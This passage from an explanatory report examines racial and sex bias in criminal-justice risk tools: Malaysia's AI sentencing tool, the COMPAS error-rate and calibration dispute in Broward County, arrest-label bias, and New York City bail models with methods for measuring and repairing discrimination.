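None of these inputs is obviously improper in itself. Judges have reasons to look at a defendant's record, and a steady job can be an argument for leniency. This makes proxies for race difficult to remove. Deleting every input correlated with race might leave little except the charge and the quantity of drugs, and a tool with so few inputs would treat defendants as alike when a judge would see important differences between them.

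Sanghvi and colleagues criticize Malaysia's sentencing tool for recording a rape victim's psychological distress only as yes or no. Two cases with very different degrees of harm can therefore have the same inputs, and the tool will then recommend the same sentence for both.

### How judges have used it

Judges do not have to follow the tool's recommendation. A 2020 analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed it in a third of the cases, according to Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (April 2022). Some judges gave shorter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave longer ones because they thought the recommendation was too weak a deterrent. Reuters does not say how many cases there were, so the proportion could be imprecise.

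If judges depart from the tool in two-thirds of cases, it can't have made sentencing close to uniform. Some departures may have been improvements, where a judge knew something relevant that the tool didn't account for. Departures for deterrence are more doubtful, since magistrates presumably disagree about how much deterrence is needed, and a defendant's sentence would again depend on which magistrate heard the case. The two-thirds figure also doesn't measure the tool's influence. A magistrate who raises a recommended 10 months to 12 might have chosen 18 without the tool, and one who follows the recommendation might have chosen the same sentence anyway.

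Modili appealed, and the High Court reduced his sentence from 12 months to 6. According to Daud, it gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the court considered the tool's 10 months excessive, disagreed with the magistrate about the local drug problem, or had another reason. The case was supposed to demonstrate consistency, but the tool, the magistrate and the High Court each produced a different sentence.

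The Blavatnik School of Government describes two later cases. In 2021 a court in Kuala Lumpur fined a man 1,800 ringgit for voluntarily causing hurt, although the tool had recommended 800 to 1,000. In 2025 a man appealed to the High Court in Sandakan, Sabah, arguing that the recommended 10-month sentence he had received for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine was excessive. The court upheld the sentence, saying the magistrate had taken all relevant considerations into account. It was four months longer than Modili's final sentence, though the two men's circumstances may have differed.

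Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected to the tool from the start. Although the tool was meant to treat people more equally, he argued that it violated Articles 5(1) and 8(1) of the Federal Constitution, which protect personal liberty and equality before the law. He also argued that the Criminal Procedure Code did not provide for the use of AI. The High Court did not rule on the constitutional question. Ismail told Reuters that the AI "acts like a senior judge", and he feared that less experienced magistrates would accept its recommendations without question.

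The Malaysian Bar complained that it had not received the guidelines before courts on the peninsula began using them, and so could not collect comments from criminal lawyers. Sanghvi and colleagues found that the courts in Sabah and Sarawak had regularly consulted lawyers, but found no sign that the authorities on the peninsula had done so.

Other lawyers welcomed the tool. Mohanakrishnan (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in M'sian courts sends shivers*, quotes Purshotaman Puvanendran, a criminal lawyer, who thought it no different from prosecutors telling a court about the trend in sentences for an offence. This is a good reply to the claim that the tool is alien to sentencing, but a weaker reply to the worry about bias, because a prosecutor's summary of past sentences can also pass on the prejudices in them. The defence can also read the cases a prosecutor cites and argue that they were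 different, which is harder to do with a percentage.

### No published audit

No one appears to have published an audit of the tool by ethnicity or nationality. The Blavatnik School of Government's survey, Daud, Sanghvi and colleagues, and Reuters do not mention one. The Khazanah Research Institute called measures such as removing race "valuable" but said they "do not make the system perfect", and it considered the five years of training data somewhat limited. These are reasons for concern, but they don't show that the tool has treated any group unfairly.

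Proxies can restore a racial gap only if past sentences contained one and the remaining inputs are correlated with race. If judges in Sabah and Sarawak had sentenced ethnic groups alike for the same conduct, there would be no gap to restore, even if occupation or nationality predicted ethnicity well. The Malaysian case therefore shows a risk of discrimination but does not prove that any has occurred.

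The tool does not use race, so it would always pass the counterfactual test that Collier used at St George's, because changing a defendant's race in the file cannot change the recommendation. To find out whether it still discriminates, an auditor would have to compare recommendations across groups of similar defendants, as researchers have done with a New York City bail model that also did not use race.

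That requires knowing the defendants' ethnicity. The developer said it removed a race variable, which suggests that the court records contained one. If so, much of the work could start from existing files. Researchers could check whether sentences from 2014 to 2019 differed by ethnicity after allowing for the offence, the drug quantity and the defendant's record. They could also train a second model to predict a defendant's race from the inputs the tool still uses. In the example with one proxy, such a model would be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

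## COMPAS and unequal error rates in Florida

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants in a Florida county about twice as often as white ones. The company that sells it replied that a given score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Both claims were largely correct. A score that means the same thing in two groups will usually produce unequal errors if police rearrest one group more often than the other.

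COMPAS also differs from the London admissions program and the Malaysian sentencing tool, which learned to reproduce the decisions of selectors and judges. COMPAS is trained to predict new arrests instead of judges' decisions, so its predictions may reflect whom the police tend to arrest.

### How Broward County used it

According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS dates from the 1990s and uses answers to 137 questions that staff ask defendants after arrest. Some are about the defendant's family and friends, such as whether a parent has ever been in jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. None is about race. The software returns scores from 1 to 10 for separate risks, including any new crime and a new violent crime. It labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The formula belongs to equivant, a company formerly called Northpointe.

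Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that made COMPAS famous, opened with two people booked into jail there. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when the child's mother shouted. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Borden scored 8 and Prater scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics from a warehouse.

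Age probably accounts for much of this contrast. In ProPublica's data, age was the best predictor of a higher score, and defendants under 25 were about 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to receive a medium or high score. Two cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters also checked thousands of cases.

### What ProPublica found

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept only those of the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 matches suggested that just under 4 percent were wrong. For the main comparison, they used 7,214 people they could follow for two years. A person counted as a reoffender if a new crime led to a jail booking within that time.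 Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count.

ProPublica treated a medium or high COMPAS score as a flag. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it rated low.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
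| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Share of the whole group with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |

COMPAS had similar overall accuracy for Black and white defendants, at 64 and 67 percent. But its mistakes about Black defendants were mostly false alarms, while its mistakes about white defendants were mostly missed reoffenders. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain this difference. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants without a new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. The separate score for violent crime also had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, at 38 percent compared with 18 percent for white defendants.

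These rates affect how long people spend in custody if courts act on the scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows what happens when a flag adds a fixed amount to a penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of two groups differ by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added six months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 1.3 months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

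### The company's reply

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the reporters relied on statistics that ignore base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the recorded outcome, here a new arrest. The company preferred to start from the people whom COMPAS flagged and ask how many of them went on to a new arrest. That share, the positive predictive value, was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. ProPublica had published both figures itself.

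A related test is calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the predicted outcome equally often in every group. A score of 7 would then indicate the same risk for a Black defendant as for a white one. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race.

A judge has good reason to want calibration. If a score of 7 meant a 60 percent chance of a new arrest for one racial group and 40 percent for the other, the judge would have an incentive to read the score differently depending on the defendant's race. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance of being flagged anyway. Researchers studying bail in New York City also compared defendants who would behave alike if released. In Broward County, no tool could have been calibrated and had equal false positive rates for both groups without near-perfect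 predictions.

### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Chouldechova connects the two measures with an identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- p is the base rate.
- PPV is the positive predictive value.
- FNR is the false negative rate.

The false positive rate can be derived by counting. In a group of N people, Np have a new arrest, and the tool flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a fraction PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the N(1 − p) people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate.

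Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.65 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups. The last two factors multiply to (0.35 / 0.65) × 0.65 = 0.35. If one group has a base rate of 50 percent, p / (1 − p) is 1 and its false positive rate is 35 percent. If the other has a base rate of 40 percent, p / (1 − p) is two-thirds and its false positive rate is 23 percent.

In a group of 1,000 people with the higher base rate, 500 have a new arrest. The tool correctly flags 325 of them and wrongly flags 175 of the other 500, or 35 percent. In a group of 1,000 with the lower base rate, 400 have a new arrest. The tool correctly flags 260 of them and wrongly flags 140 of the other 600, or about 23 percent. The rate of wrongful flags is lower in the second group because fewer people have a new arrest, so the tool makes fewer flags, both correct and false, and more people have no new arrest.

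In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about risk scores with no cut-off applied. Unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, no method can satisfy three conditions at once: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not.

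The core of the proof treats the scores as probabilities. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, x the average score of people with a new arrest, and y the average score of people without one. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of new arrests, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

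Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including a panel of judges, so replacing COMPAS with people would make the conflict harder to measure but would not remove it.

Designers can still choose which condition to give up. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates in Broward while keeping the positive predictive values equal would mean missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, compared with 28 percent under COMPAS. The other option is to give up equal predictive values, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each race. Separate cut-offs would not be uniform in the ordinary sense, since two defendants with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.

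### Can a fair score have unequal error rates?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. On its account, a fair procedure estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same cut-off to everyone. The error rates then depend on how risk is distributed within each group, including among people far from the cut-off.

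An invented example shows how error rates can differ between groups even when every risk estimate is exactly right and the cut-off is the same for everyone. Suppose that every defendant has either a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance of a new arrest, and that the tool estimates each person's chance correctly. It flags everyone at 60 percent, which is a quarter of group A and half of group B. Out of 100 people in group A, it flags 25, of whom 10 have no new arrest. In the whole group, 70 people have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 10 out of 70, or 14 percent. Out of 100 people in group B, it flags 50, and the false positive rate is 20 out of 60, or 33 percent. The false negative rates are 50 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B, so the overall pattern is much the same as in Florida.

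Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that forcing the rates to match can hurt both groups. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending in the Broward data and supposed that a court detains everyone above 25 percent. Equal false positive rates would then require a cut-off of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. One sentence in the paper reverses these cut-offs, but that would widen the gap and contradict the rest of the argument. The court would detain white defendants whom it would otherwise release, and release riskier Black defendants, whose victims would often be from their own communities. Making the predictions for Black defendants worse can also equalise the rates, but in the Broward data this worked only once those predictions were barely better than chance.

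The difference in base rates explains most of the gap in false positive rates. If white defendants had kept their own base rate but had the positive predictive value and false negative rate of Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27 percent, much closer to their actual 23 percent than to the 45 percent for Black defendants. Chouldechova found that age, sex, criminal record and current charge also explain some of the gap. Among people without a new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for those factors. The remaining difference could reflect bias, but it is also compatible with a fair score if COMPAS's other questions help to predict arrest.

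Calibration does not rule out discrimination by COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, so it scores everyone by postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse nearly every creditworthy Black applicant who lives in a poor area. A calibrated tool can therefore discriminate by failing to distinguish between members of the same group. ProPublica's figures show little sign of this in COMPAS. It ranked a randomly chosen pair of defendants correctly about 62 percent of the time, whether the pair was Black or white. A high score separated people slightly less well among Black defendants, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

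The same data do show a clear unfairness to women. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60 percent for men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. The score used in Broward ignored sex, so it overstated the risk of nearly every woman, and applying it consistently made the error worse by extending it to all of them. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Wisconsin does use sex-specific tools, and its Supreme Court accepted this in *Loomis*, a 2016 ruling about COMPAS. The tool had to take sex, a protected attribute, into account to give the same score to women and men who posed the same risk.

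### Arrests are not crimes

The results above, including the finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race, rely on new arrests as a measure of new crimes, but many crimes lead to no arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch one group's offenders more often, arrest data will overstate that group's reoffending relative to other groups, and a model trained on the data will reproduce that distortion.

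Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new crime within two years. Police arrest 300 of them in the heavily policed group and 200 in the other. A model that learns from arrests gives the groups average risks of 30 and 20 percent. If a court detains people with scores above 25 percent, it may detain most of one group and release most of the other, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate. An auditor who compares the scores with the arrest records will find the scores perfectly calibrated, because the records contain the same error.

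This also exposes the weak point in the defence based on base rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, considered scenarios in which white defendants in Broward had really reoffended as often as Black defendants but had escaped arrest more often. In most of these scenarios, the racial gap in errors grew even though the base rates were equal.

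For the true reoffending rates to match in ProPublica's data, about 296 of the white defendants without a new arrest would have to be undetected reoffenders. If COMPAS flagged the same share of them as of the white reoffenders who were caught, 155 of the 349 white defendants counted as false positives would have been flagged correctly. The white false positive rate would fall from 23 percent to 16 percent. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 77 percent of the white defendants would have reoffended, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants, so a score that looked calibrated for arrests would not have been calibrated for crime.

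Nobody knows whether this happened in Broward, and the direction of the distortion seems to vary with the crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrested Black people for drug offences more than twice as often. The study itself analysed nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders within a state. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places with a larger share of Black offenders. The study suggests that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that distrust of the police makes witnesses less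 willing to help.

Arrests for violence in those states may therefore, if anything, understate Black reoffending. That makes it harder to blame the gap in COMPAS's violence score on overpolicing. Overpolicing could more easily distort the general score, which also covers drug offences and minor crimes such as driving with an expired licence.

Adding inputs to a model can make the distortion worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. But they are also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that includes neighbourhood will assign them a higher risk. In the paper's simulations, adding neighbourhood always improved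 the prediction of arrests, but it made the prediction of crime worse when neighbourhood had little to do with how people behaved. The paper recommends leaving out an input if, among otherwise similar people, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Developers can check the association with arrests in their data, but they usually have to make an assumption about the association with crime.

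Movva (2021) goes further in *Fairness Deconstructed*, arguing that arrest data describe how police treat communities as much as how individuals behave. He would rather use the data to study the system than to score defendants. This is a strong objection to reading a score as a measure of a person's character, but a weaker one to using scores to release more people, since judges without scores also rely on arrest records.

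### Strangers on the internet and a two-variable rule

If COMPAS makes unequal errors, it matters whether people would do better. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid showed short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants to people recruited online, most with little or no experience of criminal justice. The descriptions gave seven facts, including age, sex, the charge and earlier offences, but not race. Each participant predicted whether 50 defendants would reoffend and learned after every answer whether it was right.

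Individual participants were right about 62 percent of the time on average. When the researchers pooled the answers for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that the participants' false positive rate for Black defendants was close to 40 percent, about the same as COMPAS's on these cases. Their rate for white defendants was lower. The participants reproduced the racial gap even though they never learned a defendant's race, much as one would expect from the theorem.

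Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions predicted nearly as well as COMPAS. Dressel told Popular Science, in *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, that prior convictions probably caused the unequal error rates, because Black Americans are more likely to have them. A criminal record is thus both one of the best legitimate predictors of arrest and a proxy for race.

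equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called it "highly misleading" to say that COMPAS makes its predictions from 137 inputs. Most of the questions concern a person's needs, such as treatment or housing, and do not enter the risk score. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't touch the result about accuracy. If two facts that anyone can look up predict about as well as the company's formula, a court could use a rule that every defendant is able to check.

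The human result held up less well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same answer, with participants at 64 percent accuracy and COMPAS at 65. When they changed the task to predicting violent crime, which only 11 percent of the defendants went on to commit, COMPAS reached 89 percent. Participants reached 83 percent with feedback after each case and only 60 percent without it. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have been 89 percent accurate, but participants did worse than that because they kept overestimating the danger.

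Rankings give a better comparison. One test used data from a southwestern state to compare how well participants and a rival tool, the LSI-R, identified the half of defendants most likely to return to prison. When participants had detailed information about each person, their half contained 58 percent of those who returned, barely more than a random half would. The LSI-R's half contained 74 percent. Judges seldom learn what happened to the people they released or detained, so their situation is probably closer to the experiments without feedback, although none of the participants was a judge.

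### Later reanalyses and current use

ProPublica's reporters meant to exclude people they could not follow for two years, but they mistakenly kept those who had already reoffended. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate in the dataset from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The base rates of 51 and 39 percent are therefore too high, and so are the positive predictive values. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, so adding reoffenders does not affect it, and adding typical reoffenders barely changes the false negative rate.

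The debate had focused on Black and white defendants, but a tool that is calibrated for two groups is not necessarily calibrated for a third. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, and warned that tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for minorities.

COMPAS remains in use, though how widely is unclear. In August 2025, *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper on regulation, described it as one of the more prominent tools for predicting reoffending. The paper also said that judges and parole boards had relied increasingly on such scores over the previous decade. The company equivant still sells COMPAS, with separate versions for young people, women and prisoners who have served long terms. Legislation has also spread the use of risk scores. Lin and her co-authors describe them as central to a recent federal prison reform.

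Lawyers are also still arguing about the experiment with online participants. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, published in May 2026, considers whether US courts should exclude such testimony because jurors could judge the risk just as well themselves. It concludes that the testimony can help, partly because people tend to assume that anyone who has recently been violent will be violent again, when most will not. Much of the evidence in this debate still comes from people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014, and that evidence can't show how a newer version of COMPAS performs in a county with different policing.

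## Bail in New York City and defendants of equal risk

Economists have used records of New York City's bail hearings to study whether a model would make better decisions than judges and treat Black and white defendants alike. In simulations, a model predicted which defendants would miss court more accurately than judges did. But a similar model, which did not use race, recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. A statistical correction can remove such a gap with little loss of accuracy, though it may require the court to use race openly.

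### Predicting who will miss court

Within a day or two of an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York City the judge can release the defendant without conditions, set bail or refuse release, and defendants who can't pay their bail stay in jail. The decision depends heavily on predicting how the defendant will behave if released, so it is a natural one to try a model on.

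Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who also proved the theorem about risk scores, made the best-known attempt with three colleagues in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They had data on more than 500,000 New York cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. The model used case information that is also available to judges, but it did not use race or ethnicity.

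*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, reports that if the city had jailed the same number of people but chosen them by predicted risk, failures to appear would have fallen by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 42 percent fewer people with no more failures to appear. Judges had the most trouble with the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, releasing about half of them even though this group failed to appear at 3.6 times the overall rate.

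Older evidence also suggests that judges predict poorly. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, estimated in 1977 and 1978 how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. The correlation between these estimates and actual reoffending over the next 20 years was about 0.2, so the estimates accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation.

Kleinberg's team also simulated a release rule that kept the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed no higher than their share of all defendants. Failures to appear still fell by 23.0 percent, a reduction only about 7 percent smaller than without this limit. The model's predictions still ignored race, but the release rule had to take race into account to meet the limit.

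### The outcomes nobody sees

A defendant in jail cannot miss court, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the data contain outcomes only for the defendants judges released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. At their hearings, a judge notices something worrying about 40 of them that the file doesn't record, and jails them. Of the 60 whom the judge releases, 12 miss court. A model trained on the released defendants would predict that people with this file miss court 20 percent of the time. If half of the 40 in jail would also have missed court, the true rate for all 100 is 32 percent, and the model may recommend releasing people whom the judge had good reason to jail.

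Lenient judges' decisions help to fill the gap. New York assigns judges to shifts on a rotating schedule, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 out of a similar 100. Researchers can use the model to pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. That leaves 70 people whose outcomes are all on record. If 10 of them missed court, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 70, the model's selections were better than the strict judge's.

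Kleinberg and his colleagues used random assignment in this way, but the comparison can test only a decision to jail more people. A simulation that releases people whom even lenient judges jailed has to assume something about how those people would have behaved.

Judges may also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined the same data with a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method assumes that judges predict accurately, may have information missing from the data and have their own preferences, then looks for decisions that don't fit those assumptions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This finding is more modest than the simulations might suggest.

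### Judges and equally risky defendants

A model can make fewer mistakes than judges and still distribute them unfairly. The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull therefore asked how courts treat Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A defendant has misconduct potential if, once released, he or she would miss court or be rearrested before trial.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that New York City judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Of that gap, 4.2 points, or 62 percent, remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. Differences in that potential explained the rest. The paper calls the 4.2-point gap disparate impact, a term from US law for unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that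 is neutral on its face.

Nobody can observe the misconduct potential of a defendant in jail, but the calculation needs only the average for each race. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the population average. No judge does, so the researchers extrapolated from the judges who released the largest shares of defendants. For example, if the misconduct rate among released defendants is 28 percent for judges who release 70 percent, 31 percent for those who release 80 percent and 34 percent for those who release 90 percent, the trend reaches 37 percent at full release.

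Using this method, they estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants had misconduct potential. Combining these estimates with the release and misconduct rates in a later paper by the same team gives a rough version of the calculation.

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court or be rearrested if released | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Judges released | 76.0 | 68.9 |
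| Released, then missed court or rearrested | 20.6 | 23.2 |
| Released, no misconduct | 55.4 | 45.7 |
| Release rate for people with misconduct potential | 60% | 53% |
| Release rate for people without it | 85% | 81% |

The release rate for white defendants with misconduct potential is 20.6 out of 34.6, or 60 percent, and the other rates are calculated the same way. White defendants had an advantage of 6.4 percentage points among people with misconduct potential and 3.6 points among people without it. About 39 percent of all defendants had misconduct potential, so the weighted average is 0.39 × 6.4 + 0.61 × 3.6, or about 4.7 points. The published figure of 4.2 points comes from a slightly different sample and adjusts for the time and place of each hearing.

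The usual approach, comparing defendants with similar records and charges, reduced the 4.2-point gap by 0.7 points. Arnold and colleagues think this comparison misses some of the discrimination, because decisions based on a defendant's record can also be discriminatory. If police arrest Black residents more readily, a judge who treats everyone with the same record alike will still jail Black defendants more often than white defendants who pose the same risk.

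By the paper's most conservative estimate, 87 percent of judges released equally risky Black and white defendants at different rates, and the stricter judges tended to have larger gaps. The paper attributes the gaps partly to racial bias and partly to statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses the average risk of a racial group to assess one of its members. In the paper's simulations, setting release quotas by race for the most discriminatory judges reduced the average gap by 36 percent, and setting them for all judges nearly eliminated it.

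### A model that did not use race

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applied the same test to a model that, like the one in Kleinberg's study, combined many small decision trees. The model used the current charge and the defendant's past record but not race, ethnicity or gender. It recommended release for everyone below a risk cut-off, set so that the model would release 73 percent of defendants, as the judges had.

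The model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with identical misconduct potential, out of a total racial gap of 10.4 points (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021). A simpler model, based on a widely used bail tool, had a gap of 6.7 points at equal misconduct potential.

Both of the tree model's gaps were larger than the judges' gaps, which were 6.8 points in total and 4.2 points at equal potential. Replacing the judges with this model while releasing the same number of people would therefore have made racial disparities worse. The model applied one rule to everyone and would have passed a counterfactual test on race.

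The average hides a large difference between defendants with and without misconduct potential. The release rates for each group can be roughly calculated from the published estimates.

| Release rate | White | Black | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, people without misconduct potential | 85% | 81% | 3.6 |
| Model, people without misconduct potential | 85% | 83% | 2.5 |
| Judges, people with misconduct potential | 60% | 53% | 6.4 |
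| Model, people with misconduct potential | 65% | 49% | 16.5 |

Most of the model's gap arose among people who would have missed court or been rearrested, because it released far more of the white defendants in that group. Among people who would have done neither, the model's gap was slightly smaller than the judges', and Arnold and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the model's gap from zero. Someone who worries mainly about needless detention may therefore find the model no worse than the judges, but it will seem considerably worse to someone who thinks courts should treat equally risky people alike, whatever the risk.

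### Scores and releases

In the third paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull report a much smaller number. They fitted a conventional risk model to the records of released defendants, then used it to score all 567,687 defendants. The model had 12 inputs, including age, sex, current charge and earlier convictions, but not race. Its scores were 2.5 points, or 8 percent, higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

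The 2.5-point difference is compatible with the 8-point gap in the earlier paper because the model is different and the 2.5 points are a difference between average scores, before a cut-off is applied. A small difference in scores can become a larger difference in releases. For example, if scores are spread evenly over a 50-point range, raising them by 2.5 points moves 5 percent of people over a cut-off in the middle. In New York, at the judges' detention rate, the 2024 model would have released Black defendants about 5 percentage points less often than equally risky white defendants.

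Both model figures describe scores and recommendations, which a judge might overrule. They therefore measure something different from the judges' 4.2 points, which describe what happened to real defendants.

### Where the gap in scores comes from

The 2024 model is linear, so each score is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. Analysts can therefore trace the gap to particular inputs.

Consider all the defendants who would cause no trouble if released. The average score of the Black defendants among them is the sum of each weight times their average value for that input. The same holds for the white defendants. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the gap in scores, and each input contributes its own part. The calculation is the same for defendants who would miss court or be rearrested, and the paper's measure averages the two results. In general,

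discrimination = sum over all inputs of (gap in the input at equal misconduct potential) × (weight of the input).

Suppose that 33 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants with the same misconduct potential have a prior felony conviction, and that such a conviction adds 0.15 to the predicted probability of misconduct. The 10-point gap in convictions then adds 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 points to the gap in scores. The weights and gaps in the table are invented, but the shares are close to New York's overall averages.

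| Input | Black | White | Gap (points) | Weight | Adds to score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior felony conviction | 33% | 23% | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Drunk-driving charge | 3% | 7% | −4 | −0.15 | 0.6 |
| Over 40 | 27% | 25% | 2 | −0.10 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | | 1.9 |

An input can harm a group whose members rarely have it. For example, a drunk-driving charge lowers a defendant's score, which benefits white defendants more because they have this charge more often. Being over 40 also lowers the score, but Black defendants are slightly more likely to be over 40, so this input narrows the gap a little.

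Arnold and colleagues found that, among New York City defendants with equal misconduct potential, every input differed by race, although the evidence was weaker for drug charges. Nearly all of these gaps raised the scores of Black defendants, so few of them offset each other.

The formula also explains why a uniform rule can discriminate in this sense. The rule gives the same score to everyone with the same file, but people who would behave the same way may have different files. For example, one may have been convicted of something that police in the other's neighbourhood would have ignored.

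### Repairing the inputs

The repair removes each input's gap before the model uses it. In the example, the court would subtract 0.10 from the felony entry of every Black defendant, so someone with a conviction would have 0.9 instead of 1, and someone without one would have −0.1 instead of 0. The average for equally risky defendants would then be 23 percent in both groups. Once the court has done this for every input, all the gaps in the formula are zero, so the total is zero whatever the weights. The researchers then calculate new weights to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

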